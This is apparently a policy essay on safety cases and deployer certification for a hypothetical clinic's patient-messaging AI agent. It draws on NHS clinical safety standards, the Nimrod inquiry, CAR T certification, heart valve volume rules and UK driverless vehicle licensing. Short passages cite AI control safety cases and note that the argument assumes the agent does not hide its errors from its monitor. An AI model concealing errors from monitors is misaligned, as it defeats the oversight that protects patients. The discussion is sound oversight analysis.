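Suppose the clinic group has run these drills and now has queue logs, the nurses' scores on planted errors, timings from a midnight switch-off and a contract that keeps the old version available. A regulator still has to judge whether this evidence justifies letting the agent answer patients. Sujan (2016) describes how companies in industries such as petrochemicals have to make the argument themselves and submit it to the regulator as a *safety case*, which must show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

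### The parts of a safety case

The argument starts from a *top claim*, which has to be specific enough to be proved false, such as "The group will end any tenfold rise in serious errors within 20 hours." "The agent is safe" is too vague, because nobody can say what would disprove it. The *context* defines what the claim covers, such as the version of the agent, the kinds of patient and the number of messages a day. If any of these changes, the group has to review the case.

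The group then breaks the top claim into *sub-claims* that are easier to check, for example that nurses notice a rise in errors quickly and that they can restore the previous version. Together, the sub-claims should be enough to establish the top claim. These are not, because the nurse who notices the errors might have no authority to switch off the agent, so the case needs another sub-claim about authority. A gap like this is much easier to spot in a short list of claims than in 200 pages of policies.

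Each sub-claim needs evidence that could have come out differently, such as a drill that staff might have failed, rather than a policy stating that staff will respond promptly. Finally, the group lists the known weaknesses of its own argument and explains why it accepts them. Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder, and Habli's *Safety Cases* treats the appraisal of evidence as an unsolved research problem.

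AI researchers began adapting the method to advanced models in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for its safety. Google DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme is an argument from inability, so it requires almost no assumptions about who deploys the model. An argument from controls requires many more. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched one for an agent working inside an AI company, and it holds only if the controls are at least as effective in deployment as they were in testing. An AI company can check this on its own computers, but if it sells the agent to a clinic, it cannot know whether anyone there reads the alarms, so the clinic has to supply that part of the argument.

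### A short case for the clinic group

The group's top claim might be that if a fault raises the rate of serious errors to 1 in 500 answers, the group will end the fault within 20 hours at least nine times out of ten. In 20 hours the fault adds 15 serious errors, which uses up the slack in the group's monthly error budget.

The safety case covers the current version of the agent, which answers 10,000 messages a day from adults at the group's own clinics. An automated monitor catches 90% of serious errors, and nurses check every answer it flags. The case does not cover scheduling cancer scans, where an error could stay hidden for years.

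The group divides the 20 hours among four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing: a nurse checks each flagged answer within 1 hour, even when referrals double | Three months of rotas and queue logs; an unannounced drill with doubled referrals | A drug recall might triple referrals |
| Detection: within 15.5 hours, the monitor has flagged enough errors that nurses recognise to trigger the stopping rule | Nurses' and monitor's scores on planted errors; a planted fault | The monitor reads the same medication lists as the agent |
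| Decision: the nurse on duty switches off the agent within 30 minutes | Written authority; telephone drills at night | Staff may hesitate more when the alarm is real |
| Rollback: within 3 hours the group restores and checks the previous version, or moves to urgent messages only | Timed drills; the supplier's contract to keep the old version; one full day without the agent | Nurses working by hand can answer only 18% of messages |

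Detection takes most of the time and is the hardest step to prove. Suppose the nurses recognised 42 of 60 planted errors, or 70%. During the fault, the monitor flags 18 real errors a day, so the nurses would recognise 12.6 of them on average. The group's rule was to switch off the agent after six confirmed errors in a day, and the monitor would flag the sixth error that the nurses recognise after about 11 hours on average. But errors arrive irregularly, and in 18% of faults the sixth would come after the 15.5-hour limit. The top claim allows only 10%, so the case fails.

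If the group instead stops the agent after five confirmed errors, it misses the limit in only 9% of faults and would switch off an agent that is working properly on only about one day in a hundred. Writing the safety case led the group to improve its rule before any patient was harmed, which is a better reason to write one than having the finished document.

Even with the new rule, though, the claim holds only if nurses recognise at least 69% of the errors they see. A score of 42 out of 60 planted errors is 70%, but with so few errors in the test, the true rate could be as low as 57%, and the group would then be late for one fault in five. To be confident that the rate is at least 69%, an assessor would want the nurses to find about 49 of the 60. If they did no better than the primary care doctors who missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-written drafts, the group would be late for about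 two faults in three.

Some of the weaknesses require changes to the system. The detection claim fails if an update cuts off both the agent and the monitor from the medication lists, so the group also needs the alarm for failed attempts to fetch a list. The group cannot address every weakness itself. The calculation assumes that the agent is not hiding its errors from the monitor. Only the developer's tests can support that assumption, so the group's safety case is incomplete without one from the developer.

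### England's two standards

England's National Health Service (NHS) asks for safety cases from both the manufacturers of health software, under the standard DCB0129, and the organisations that deploy it, under DCB0160. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the first versions to 2009 and the current ones to 2018. These standards are the closest real trial of asking deployers to write safety cases, although they apply to health software in general, most of which is not AI.

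The manufacturer first goes through its product function by function and asks what could go wrong for a patient. It enters each hazard in a *hazard log*, along with the possible clinical effect, the controls and the remaining risk. It then sets out its safety argument and evidence in a clinical safety case report. Shahidipour, a regulatory specialist at NHS England, explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (2026) that the manufacturer must share this report with the deployer, including any controls it leaves to the deployer. For example, the supplier of the clinic's agent might make the clinic responsible for checking the link to the medication lists after every update.

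The deployer then does its own assessment. It appoints a *clinical safety officer*, who according to NHS England must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. The officer may hold workshops with staff to find hazards that the manufacturer could not have known about, such as a link to an old records system or a clinic with no nurse on Sunday nights. The deployer logs these hazards, applies the controls passed on by the manufacturer, adds its own and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It writes a second safety case report, and the officer signs off the system for use. The deployer must then log safety incidents and reassess the risks when it updates or retires the system.

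A manufacturer can write one safety case for all its customers, but each deployer needs its own, so 50 hospitals that bought the clinic's agent would write 50 cases. A small practice without a qualified officer can ask its local health authorities for help, but it remains responsible for the result.

According to Shahidipour, the standards exempt medical software built into a physical device, such as an insulin pump, and stand-alone medical software that is not part of a health IT system. The clinic's agent reads patients' records and advises them on their care, so the standards would probably apply to it.

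The law has required NHS organisations to "have regard to" the standards, which means taking them seriously but leaves some room to depart from them. An amendment in July 2025 changed this wording to "must comply", and another in February 2026 allowed the duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these stronger powers for future versions of the standards, but the old duty still applies to the current ones.

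The more serious difference from a capacity gate is that the deployer approves itself. Nobody outside the organisation has to read its case before the system goes live, and no central body records whether the case exists. The standards also let the deployer decide what to measure, so a hospital could write a case without ever timing a rollback. In *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, Khozam (2025), a pharmacist at a London trust, wants national policy turned into daily controls, including version records, audit trails and rollback run by clinical teams. Since Khozam is asking for these controls, hospitals presumably do not already have them.

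### How many NHS tools have a safety case

Until 2025 nobody knew how many organisations followed the standards. To find out, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, questioned 239 organisations under England's freedom of information law, which obliges public bodies to answer. Most were NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and integrated care boards, which plan care for an area. Of the 239, 204 replied, and 178 reported how many digital tools they used, 14,747 in total. A product used by 30 trusts is counted 30 times, which is appropriate because each trust needs its own safety case.

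Fewer organisations could report which tools had safety cases, and the percentages therefore apply to smaller totals.

| Safety cases on record | Share of tools | Tools counted |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The best-known result is that 70.1% of tools have no documented assurance: 5,982 of the 8,536 tools counted, across 143 organisations, had neither case on record. Oskrochi and colleagues also estimated that there are more than 10,000 such tools, by assuming that the same share applied to about 6,200 deployments for which they lacked complete answers. The share may well be higher in those organisations, since they could not produce the records, but nobody has measured it.

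The most important figure for a capacity gate is the share of tools with a deployer's safety case. This was about 22%, including tools that also had a manufacturer's case. Trusts had the manufacturer's case on record for only about 26% of tools, so for most tools they did not have the document they were supposed to start from.

Across the 147 organisations with usable figures, the median share of tools with both cases was 25.6%. The share for all tools together was lower, at 17.3%, which suggests that organisations with many tools tend to have cases for a smaller share of them. Sixteen organisations had no cases, and 13 had both cases for every tool. Eight of those 13 were care boards, which typically use about three tools. The other five were trusts with up to 50 tools each, so full compliance is possible in a sizeable organisation, but 111 trusts gave figures and only these five had achieved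 it.

Oskrochi and colleagues also report that three organisations held a deployer's case for every tool. The full number must be higher, because the 13 organisations with both cases for every tool also count. The three probably had only the deployer's case, which would bring the total to at least 16.

The organisations reported these figures themselves and used different definitions of what to count. Some trusts listed three tools and one listed 1,115, while one respondent counted only its "five core" patient record systems. A narrow definition would make a trust look better than it is. Oskrochi and colleagues did not read the safety cases, so they counted a careful analysis and a copied template the same. They also left out general practice, where the clinic group would belong. Two of the researchers sell clinical safety services and so have an interest in finding a shortage, although the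 count does not depend on their opinions.

### Too few officers for too many tools

The same researchers later studied the reasons using written comments from the original replies and new figures on staff time. BMJ Group, whose journal *BMJ Innovations* published the analysis in August 2026, summarises four causes: staff did not understand the standards well, organisations lacked the means to track their tools, their checks did not work properly, and they treated safety work as an extra duty for someone with another job. The follow-up's totals are slightly higher, at 211 replies and 14,848 tools.

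Trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average, and care boards had 0.4. The average trust in the original study used 107 tools, so each full-time officer would look after about 80. That leaves fewer than three working days a year for each tool, including new safety cases, updates and incidents. This is probably an overestimate, because many officers did the work alongside other duties. In 11 organisations the role belonged to a senior leader such as the chief nurse, who has the authority to stop a system but very little time to examine it.

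Training is also short. Oskrochi and colleagues put it at 9 to 12 hours, much of it online, before an officer qualifies. They add that officers need the confidence to challenge senior managers, for example when a manager wants to sign a contract. A new officer with one or two days of training and another full-time job is poorly placed to do that.

Ben Jeeves, who chairs a national council of safety officers, told Digital Health in *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* that the findings were "alarming but not surprising". He said the gap will persist if organisations add tools faster than they add officers. A capacity gate for AI would add to these officers' work. If the clinic group's supplier updates the agent every ten weeks, the officer has to review the safety case five times a year for that one tool.

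### Missing paperwork and actual danger

A low count of documents does not establish that patients are in danger, as *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance* (Pavard, 2026) points out. Pavard writes for a consultancy that helps organisations meet these standards. Many of the tools are old, and staff have learned to manage their risks. Some manufacturers have probably written a safety case that the trust never requested or kept. Pavard also finds no published evidence that more safety officers would improve patients' outcomes. Clinicians who write safety cases spend less time with patients.

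Pavard is right that Oskrochi and colleagues counted documents and had no data on harm. In reply to the argument about old systems, they say that faults can go unnoticed for a very long time. An error in one version of QRISK2, which estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, affected more than 260,000 people over seven years. Years of use without complaints are therefore weak evidence of safety. But the examples do not establish that a safety case would have caught the faults. The QRISK2 error was in the software's coding, and a hospital's own assessment could easily have missed it.

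The argument from experience is weaker for AI agents. Staff who have used the same prescribing system for ten years may know its common faults, but staff using an agent that changed last month do not have that knowledge.

Some of the missing paperwork is also direct evidence of weak oversight, whether or not it has led to harm. Twenty-five organisations replied to the request without giving any figures. Some said they did not hold the information, and others said it would take too long to collect, in some cases because they had no central register of clinical systems. If a supplier announced a dangerous fault, a hospital without a register would first have to find out which wards used the product, which would add to its time to containment. An assessor could identify this problem by asking whether the hospital keeps a register.

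Pavard's complaint about duplication also has merit. Safety officers across the country write down the same training needs and technical requirements for the same product. Oskrochi and colleagues also want trusts to share their assessments. For the clinic's agent, every deployer could start from a common list of hazards, including the loss of the medication lists. They could not share drill results, because one group's ability to wake a nurse at 3 a.m. is no evidence that another can. Sharing the general part of the assessment would leave officers more time for the local part, which a capacity gate depends on.

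### The review of the standards

NHS England is now reviewing both standards and has so far made no firm proposals. Its public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. The 41 questions in the consultation paper include whether low-risk tools should face fewer requirements, whether the standards should still require a safety officer, what qualifications that person needs, how to treat old systems, and whether the guidance should extend to AI.

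NHS England's 2025 focus groups give some idea of how the standards may change. All 11 groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory, and many participants favoured stricter requirements for riskier tools. The groups also found that the standards don't adequately cover AI or monitoring after a system goes live, and that compliance isn't adequately enforced. These priorities are sensible, and better coverage of monitoring would bring the deployer's case closer to the one written for the clinic group. But better standards alone would not give a trust more officers. HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* reports that the government plans to abolish NHS England, so it is also uncertain who will finish the work.

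A separate recommendation comes closer to making deployment depend on the deployer's capacity for oversight. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposed in September 2026 that some AI medical devices reach the market in stages. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, early deployment could happen through partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. These deployments would have extra risk controls and produce evidence for full authorisation. The commission also wants a "readiness toolbox" that providers can use to assess themselves.

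The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). If providers can demonstrate readiness by filling in a form about themselves, the new route will have the same weakness as DCB0160. The route would also apply only to products that the law treats as medical devices, which may not include every agent that answers patients' messages.

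### The Nimrod inquiry

Critics of safety cases have a strong example in the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which was expensive and wrong. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the work to contractors, who produced the safety case in 2004 and 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, later said in a speech that the safety case generated a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe when it "manifestly was not" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*).

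Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultants' fees at more than £3 million. The inquiry found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Because the aircraft had flown for decades, nearly everyone involved already believed it was safe, so they documented that belief instead of testing it. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes the inquiry's warning that people can come to treat a safety case as a paper "vault" in which to deposit risks and forget them.

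Something similar could happen at the clinic. The agent has answered messages for a year without a known disaster, the managers want to keep it, and a consultant offers to write the safety case. The consultant would find plenty of reassuring evidence, and nobody involved would have much reason to look for the fault in the medication lists.

Parts of the NHS already show signs of this. Mawson (2026), in *How tick-box compliance risks patients' lives*, sees box-ticking among both manufacturers and deployers. Oskrochi and colleagues know of safety cases that organisations copied from one another, barely adapted from a template or never updated. Concentric Health, which sells software for recording patients' consent, gives customers a partly written deployer's case in its *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*. The template usefully leaves space for local controls, but it already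 includes the finding that all hazards are acceptable or tolerable and need no further mitigation. A hospital could easily adopt that conclusion before its own officer had looked at anything.

Wilkinson defends safety cases in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objecting that a critique of the method gives far more attention to Nimrod, where a safety case failed badly, than to people who have found safety cases useful. This is a fair complaint about balance, but Wilkinson concedes that there is little rigorous evidence that safety cases work, because major accidents are rare and many other things influence them. Sujan reports the same lack of evidence, and nobody has proof of how often safety cases succeed.

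The inquiry itself also recommended keeping safety cases, but having organisations write them in-house and making them more focused and proportionate. Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a British rail disaster, had described them as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, compares building one to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. That is true, but a regulator cannot inspect attitudes. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* gives a more practical warning against cases written by the wrong people and far from everyday work. In the clinic group, the nurses who handle the alarms should therefore help write the claims about detection, even if the group has to hire a safety officer from outside.

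Most NHS tools have no safety case on record, which is the opposite of the Nimrod programme's problem. Strict enforcement could easily give the NHS Nimrod's problem instead. If a regulator demanded a deployer's case for every tool by next year, a trust with 107 tools and 1.3 officers would have little choice but to buy templates and sign them. Requiring full cases only for the riskiest tools would reduce this pressure. Those tools should include any AI agent that advises patients without a nurse's approval.

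Drills offer some further protection. The contractors could declare the Nimrod safe without a test that might have proved them wrong. The clinic group cannot do this as easily if its case states that the night nurse will switch off the agent within 30 minutes, because an assessor can phone at 3 a.m. and time it. Drills only help with claims that can be tested, though. The claim "we have identified all significant hazards" will always depend on the judgement of whoever looked for them, and the Nimrod case failed because hazards were missed.

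Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence on whether deployers' safety cases work in England, where some NHS trusts have no safety cases, others have one for every tool, and many use the same products. They could plant the same harmless fault in copies of one product at 20 trusts with a good safety case and 20 without one, then compare how long each group took to notice the fault and restore a safe service. If the two groups took equally long, a regulator would do better to require this kind of drill instead of a safety case.

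## Certifying hospitals and driverless fleet operators

Under England's safety case standards, each deployer approves itself. Some regulators go further by approving a product and then deciding separately which organisations may use it, much as a capacity gate would. American agencies have done this for a cancer treatment and for replacement heart valves, and Britain plans to do it for driverless vehicles. None of these schemes was designed for general-purpose AI, but the two American ones have run long enough for officials to relax or end them, so they offer some evidence on what such a gate achieves and when it can safely be removed.

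### Hospitals certified for CAR T cell therapy

CAR T cell therapy treats some blood cancers. A laboratory takes a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, and adds a gene that makes them attack the cancer. A hospital then infuses the altered cells back into the patient. The first such product, Kymriah, reached the American market in August 2017.

The treatment can provoke two dangerous reactions, usually within days. In *cytokine release syndrome*, the immune system produces so many signalling proteins that the patient develops a high fever and, in severe cases, very low blood pressure and organ failure. The other reaction, neurological toxicity, ranges from confusion to seizures and fatal swelling of the brain. The drug tocilizumab blocks one of the signals and often controls cytokine release syndrome if doctors give it early. It helps much less with neurological toxicity, which doctors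 treat mainly with steroids.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the therapy only in hospitals prepared for these reactions. It did this through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme it can require for a medicine with serious risks. The hospitals and their associated clinics had to be specially certified and have immediate access to tocilizumab on site (FDA, 2025).

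The prescribing information for Yescarta, another of these products, was more specific and required a certified hospital to hold at least two doses of tocilizumab for each patient, ready to give within two hours. To be certified, the hospital had to appoint an authorised representative, who completed the programme's training and made sure that the staff who prescribed, dispensed or gave the cells were trained too. The hospital also had to report serious cases of either reaction, keep records and accept audits.

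The manufacturers ran the programmes, including the certification and the audits. This cost the FDA little and made enforcement easy, because a manufacturer controls every shipment and can stop supplying a hospital that breaks the rules. But a manufacturer that suspends a hospital also loses a customer. The arrangement also duplicated work, since a hospital that offered all six covered products had to deal with four companies.

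The tocilizumab condition is an unusually good test of an organisation's readiness because it specifies a known failure, a remedy and a time limit, and an auditor can check much of it by inspecting the pharmacy's refrigerator. A comparable condition for the clinic group might require it to keep the agent's previous version tested and ready to take over within three hours.

### Why the FDA ended the programme

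The FDA ended the requirement for all six products on 26 June 2025. It reasoned that cancer specialists now had long experience with both reactions and established guidelines for them, and that reports of the reactions had remained stable. It also wanted to spare hospitals the burden of certification and to improve access, particularly for rural patients. In the FDA press announcement, Richard Pazdur, who directed the agency's cancer centre, gave hospitals' greater experience as the main reason. The agency had already approved a seventh product, Aucatzyl, without a REMS in November 2024.

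The products' labels still carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American medicine. Manufacturers must still report adverse events and follow patients for 15 years to look for later cancers and other long-term harm. The FDA now advises doctors to monitor patients for at least two weeks, including daily for at least the first week, and advises patients to stay near a healthcare facility and avoid driving for two weeks. Under the previous labels, patients were supposed to stay near the hospital for four weeks and avoid driving for eight.

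The FDA expects more rural patients to get the treatment but offers no measurement of this. It changed the certification rule and the travel advice on the same day, so if rural numbers rise, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. For some families, two fewer weeks in a hotel may matter more than whether the hospital is certified. Manufacturers also still choose which hospitals to supply, and a hospital still needs specialists to treat the reactions.

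The safety evidence is equally hard to interpret, because stable reports are compatible with three explanations. Certification may have kept patients safe, or it may never have been necessary because the large cancer centres that first offered the therapy would have stocked tocilizumab anyway. The FDA's own explanation is that certification mattered in 2017 and stopped mattering as skill spread. Every hospital that legally gave the six products had a certificate, so there are no uncertified hospitals to compare them with. The FDA also does not say how many patients had the treatment or what share of them became seriously ill.

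Its explanation, that doctors learned to recognise the reactions earlier and treat them sooner, is still the most plausible, since eight years of practice very likely made some difference. But that is a judgement based on how medicine usually develops, and the data do not show that the gate worked or that it was never needed.

Ending the programme creates a comparison group for the first time, but the comparison will take years. Suppose, using invented rates, that experienced hospitals lose 1 patient in 200 to these reactions and newcomers lose 1 in 100. Researchers would need about 4,700 patients from each kind of hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 100 newcomers treated 10 patients each a year, that would take nearly five years, and about two dozen more of their patients would have died than if experienced hospitals had treated them.

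Researchers could learn much sooner by recording how long each patient with cytokine release syndrome waits for tocilizumab, because every affected patient provides a waiting time, whereas very few die. A regulator that introduces a capacity gate for AI should likewise collect containment times from the first day, at organisations both inside and outside the gate. Otherwise it will eventually have to rely on the same weak evidence when deciding whether to end the gate.

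### Minimum volumes for heart valves

Transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR) lets doctors replace a narrowed heart valve without opening the chest, by pushing the new valve through a blood vessel, usually from the groin. If the valve slips or an artery tears, a surgeon may have to open the chest at once. The FDA approves each make of valve, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, decides which hospitals it will pay to implant the valves. Most patients are old enough for Medicare, so a hospital it won't pay can hardly run a TAVR programme.

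Medicare's main test is how many procedures a hospital performs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) set the first minimums in May 2012 in its *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR)*. CMS changed them in its *National Coverage Determination (NCD) Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR)* (2019).

| | 2012 | 2019 |
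|---|---|---|
| To start a programme | 50 aortic valve replacements in the past year, 10 of them in high-risk patients | 50 open-heart operations in the past year and 20 aortic valve procedures in the past two |
| To keep it | 20 aortic valve replacements a year, and 20 TAVRs a year by the heart team | 50 aortic valve replacements a year by either method, including 20 TAVRs |
| Related heart work | 1,000 catheterisations a year, including 400 to open coronary arteries | 300 procedures a year to open coronary arteries |

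Hospitals could also meet the conditions for keeping a programme by reaching double the numbers over two years. Both rules also required heart valve surgery on site, suitable intensive care, and a surgeon and a cardiologist working together on each procedure. Under the 2019 rule, a surgeon joining a new programme needed to have performed 100 open-heart operations in their career, at least 25 of them on the aortic valve.

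A hospital that has never performed TAVR has no record with it, so CMS counts its experience with similar procedures instead. An oversight requirement for deploying AI would face the same difficulty with a clinic that has never used an AI agent. MedTech Dive reported that the 2019 CMS rule made it easier to start a TAVR programme but raised the number of procedures needed to keep one, so a new hospital got a chance to learn and then had to stay in practice.

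### Counting procedures or counting deaths

According to LaPointe, who covered the 2019 decision, medical societies had opposed lower minimums because patients died more often at hospitals that did few procedures. The best-known evidence, published the same year, is an analysis by Sreekanth Vemulapalli and colleagues of 113,662 TAVR procedures at 555 American hospitals between 2015 and 2017. For procedures done by the usual route, through the groin, they compared the quarter of hospitals with the fewest procedures (an average of 27 a year) with the quarter that had the most (143). After adjusting for differences between patients, they found 30-day death rates of 3.19% at the low-volume hospitals and 2.66% at the high-volume ones. The gap remained when they left out each hospital's first year, so beginners' mistakes do not explain all of it.

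The difference is one extra death for about every 190 patients, or one every seven years at a hospital that treats 27 a year. This harm is real but modest, and a patient who cannot travel to a larger hospital may face a greater risk from going without a new valve. The study also leaves the cause uncertain. Frequent practice may make teams better, or good teams may attract more patients. A minimum that pushed patients towards busier hospitals would improve the teams there only if practice makes teams better, though patients who moved might benefit either way.

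Three Californian physicians asked for the review that led to the 2019 rule. Citeline's *CMS Is Taking Another Look At Its TAVR Coverage Rules* reports their objection that the minimums needlessly kept smaller hospitals from offering patients an alternative to open surgery. A minimum also creates a bad incentive, because a hospital that has done 18 TAVRs by December has a reason to find two more patients. An AI regulator should be wary of similar quotas. If the clinic group had to handle a certain number of messages or incidents to stay certified, it would gain by using the agent more or by classifying minor complaints as incidents. Planted faults give its nurses practice without creating that incentive.

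The obvious alternative to volume requirements is to judge hospitals by their results, and Inside Health Policy reported in 2019 that CMS was already considering outcome measures as possible replacements. But results are least informative for the small hospitals that regulators worry about most. A hospital that performs 20 procedures a year with a 3% death rate has a 54% chance of a year without a death, and one with a 6% death rate still has a 29% chance. By the rule of three, ruling out a 6% rate would take about 50 patients in a row without a death, or two and a half years of procedures. A hospital with a 3% death rate would have only about a one in five chance of achieving that.

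Hospitals can reduce this problem by combining deaths with more common complications, such as strokes and kidney injuries. Medicare's rules made that possible by requiring every TAVR hospital to send its results to a national, audited registry, which had to follow patients for at least a year. The registry also had to be able to show which features of patients, practitioners and hospitals predicted each complication. Vemulapalli and colleagues drew their data from this registry. The TAVR rules therefore gave CMS a way to find out whether volume mattered, which the CAR T programme lacked.

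CMS may now weaken that arrangement. In December 2025 it opened a new review after a request from Edwards Lifesciences, the leading maker of these valves, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR* (2025). *Proposed TAVR NCD Released* (2026), from SCAI, a society of heart specialists, reports that in June 2026 CMS proposed dropping the minimums for hospitals, revising the competence requirements for doctors and allowing a single operator. Hospitals would still need heart surgery on site, but the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026) notes that the proposal did not explicitly require them to take part in a registry.

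Judging hospitals by results makes little sense if they are allowed to stop recording them. In a joint letter, three societies of cardiologists and heart surgeons, ACC, SCAI and STS (2026), asked CMS to keep the registry and to consider a hospital's performance instead of relying on rigid volume requirements for each doctor. CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) View Public Comments* (2026) includes a similar warning about the registry. The Heart Valve Disease Policy Task Force (2026), a group of 30 leaders including clinicians and patient advocates, strongly supported ending the volume minimums for hospitals.

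CMS finalised its decision on 11 September 2026. Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026) reports that Medicare will now also pay for patients with severe narrowing but no symptoms, as long as evidence collection continues for that group. CMS ended the requirement to develop evidence for patients with symptoms. Zenopa does not report whether CMS dropped the volume minimums as proposed. In response to the decision, the societies stressed the "essential role" of registries, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, STS and SCAI Issue Joint Statement on TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026).

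### Britain's separate licence for operators

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes closest to making an AI system's deployment depend on the deployer's capacity to oversee it. The government first authorises the vehicle, which must be able to drive itself safely and legally. A company, probably the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives. If nobody on board is in charge of the vehicle, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. One company could hold both roles, as Waymo does in San Francisco, but it would have to qualify for each.

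The Act gives the operator general responsibility for the "detection of, and response to, problems" during a journey. To obtain a licence, the operator must pass three tests:

- It must be of good repute.
- It must be in good financial standing.
- It must be capable of carrying out its duties competently.

British bus and lorry companies already face similar tests, and the Act lets ministers give some of the work to the traffic commissioners who license them. Good repute and sound finances do not show that anyone will respond when a car stops at a dark junction, though an operator short of money may cut the staff who would. The competence test could cover this, but the Act does not say how to measure competence, which makes the test much vaguer than requiring hospitals to have two doses of tocilizumab for each patient.

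Regulations have to supply the detail. They may cover how the government grants, renews, suspends and withdraws licences, and may require operators to meet conditions attached to an individual licence. A useful condition would limit an operator to the number of cars it could handle in a drill based on the San Francisco blackout. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

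Until then, companies can apply for a pilot permit to carry passengers without a driver. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that this route opened in May 2026 but that nobody had used it by early September. London's first service, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched on 3 September, operates under the ordinary rules for private hire cars, which require a human driver. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). The trial may produce good evidence about the cars but little about remote oversight, because the person who deals with problems sits behind the wheel.

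The government grants permits for driverless services in London but needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL). The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) notes that TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide but has given no date. The committee heard about poor coordination between driverless cars and emergency services, and heard no convincing plan for helping a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill. It wants applicants to explain how they would handle such events, and would prefer TfL to license the services itself.

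These questions are about the operator, so TfL cannot answer them with American safety figures for the car. The committee doubts that those figures would hold even for the car on London's more complicated streets. It also points out that consent is TfL's only chance to influence whether a permit is granted. TfL would therefore be wise to ask for a drill with London's ambulance and fire crews before it consents.

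### How the regimes compare

| | CAR T programme | Heart valve rule of 2019 | Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regime measures | Staff training, procedures and a stock of tocilizumab | Numbers of procedures, facilities and experience | Repute, finances and competence |
| Who checks | The manufacturer, under FDA rules | CMS, with an audited registry of results | The government, possibly with traffic commissioners |
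| How an organisation loses approval | The manufacturer stops supplying it | Medicare stops paying for the procedure | The government suspends or withdraws its licence |
| How the gate ends | The FDA ended it in 2025, citing experience | CMS reviews it on request and proposed dropping hospital minimums in 2026 | Ministers can change the regulations |

The CAR T programme measured the response to a failure most directly of the three. The heart valve rule uses a team's past activity to predict its performance. Past activity is easier to count and harder to fake, but a busy hospital can still respond badly when an artery tears. A certification rule for AI deployers could combine the two approaches by requiring both a drill and a record of earlier faults, with more weight on the drill for newcomers.

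The developer of a hosted AI model has even more control than the maker of a CAR T product, because it can cut off a customer within seconds. But a hospital that loses its CAR T supply stops treating new patients, whereas a clinic group that suddenly loses its agent has 10,000 messages a day to answer. The regulator would need to give the group time to move to its fallback, or let it continue with fewer patients. If the group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can't cut it off, so the regulator has to act against the group directly.

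Those who want a gate to end are also better organised than those who might suffer if it ends too early. Edwards, which asked for the latest heart valve review, will probably sell more valves as a result, and the Californian physicians wanted more hospitals to qualify. Large hospitals may have the opposite interest, since strict minimums protect them from competition. Reviews held on a fixed timetable depend less on who asks for them. American law requires the manufacturer to assess a REMS within 18 months, within three years and again in the seventh year. It also lets the FDA impose a new one on an approved medicine if new dangers are discovered.

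### What changes with general-purpose AI

Hospitals used each CAR T product for a few blood cancers, but the clinic group can move its agent from messages to cancer scans, where errors may stay hidden for years, just by changing the agent's instructions. A certificate for an AI deployer therefore has to list the uses it covers. The regulator could check some things once for all uses, such as the night nurse's authority to switch the agent off and the group's record of which versions it has run. It would have to test the group's ability to detect errors separately for each use.

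Experience is less useful when versions change quickly. The CAR T products that hospitals gave in 2025 were much like those of 2017, so what staff learned from one patient helped them with the next. An AI supplier that updates its agent every ten weeks would release about 40 versions in eight years. A nurse who has switched off one version can switch off the next, but may not recognise its mistakes. Heart valves pose a milder form of this problem because manufacturers bring out new models, and Medicare's rules require new teams to have whatever training the device maker specifies. For the clinic group, an update could invalidate the measured detection rate while leaving the rest of the certificate in force.

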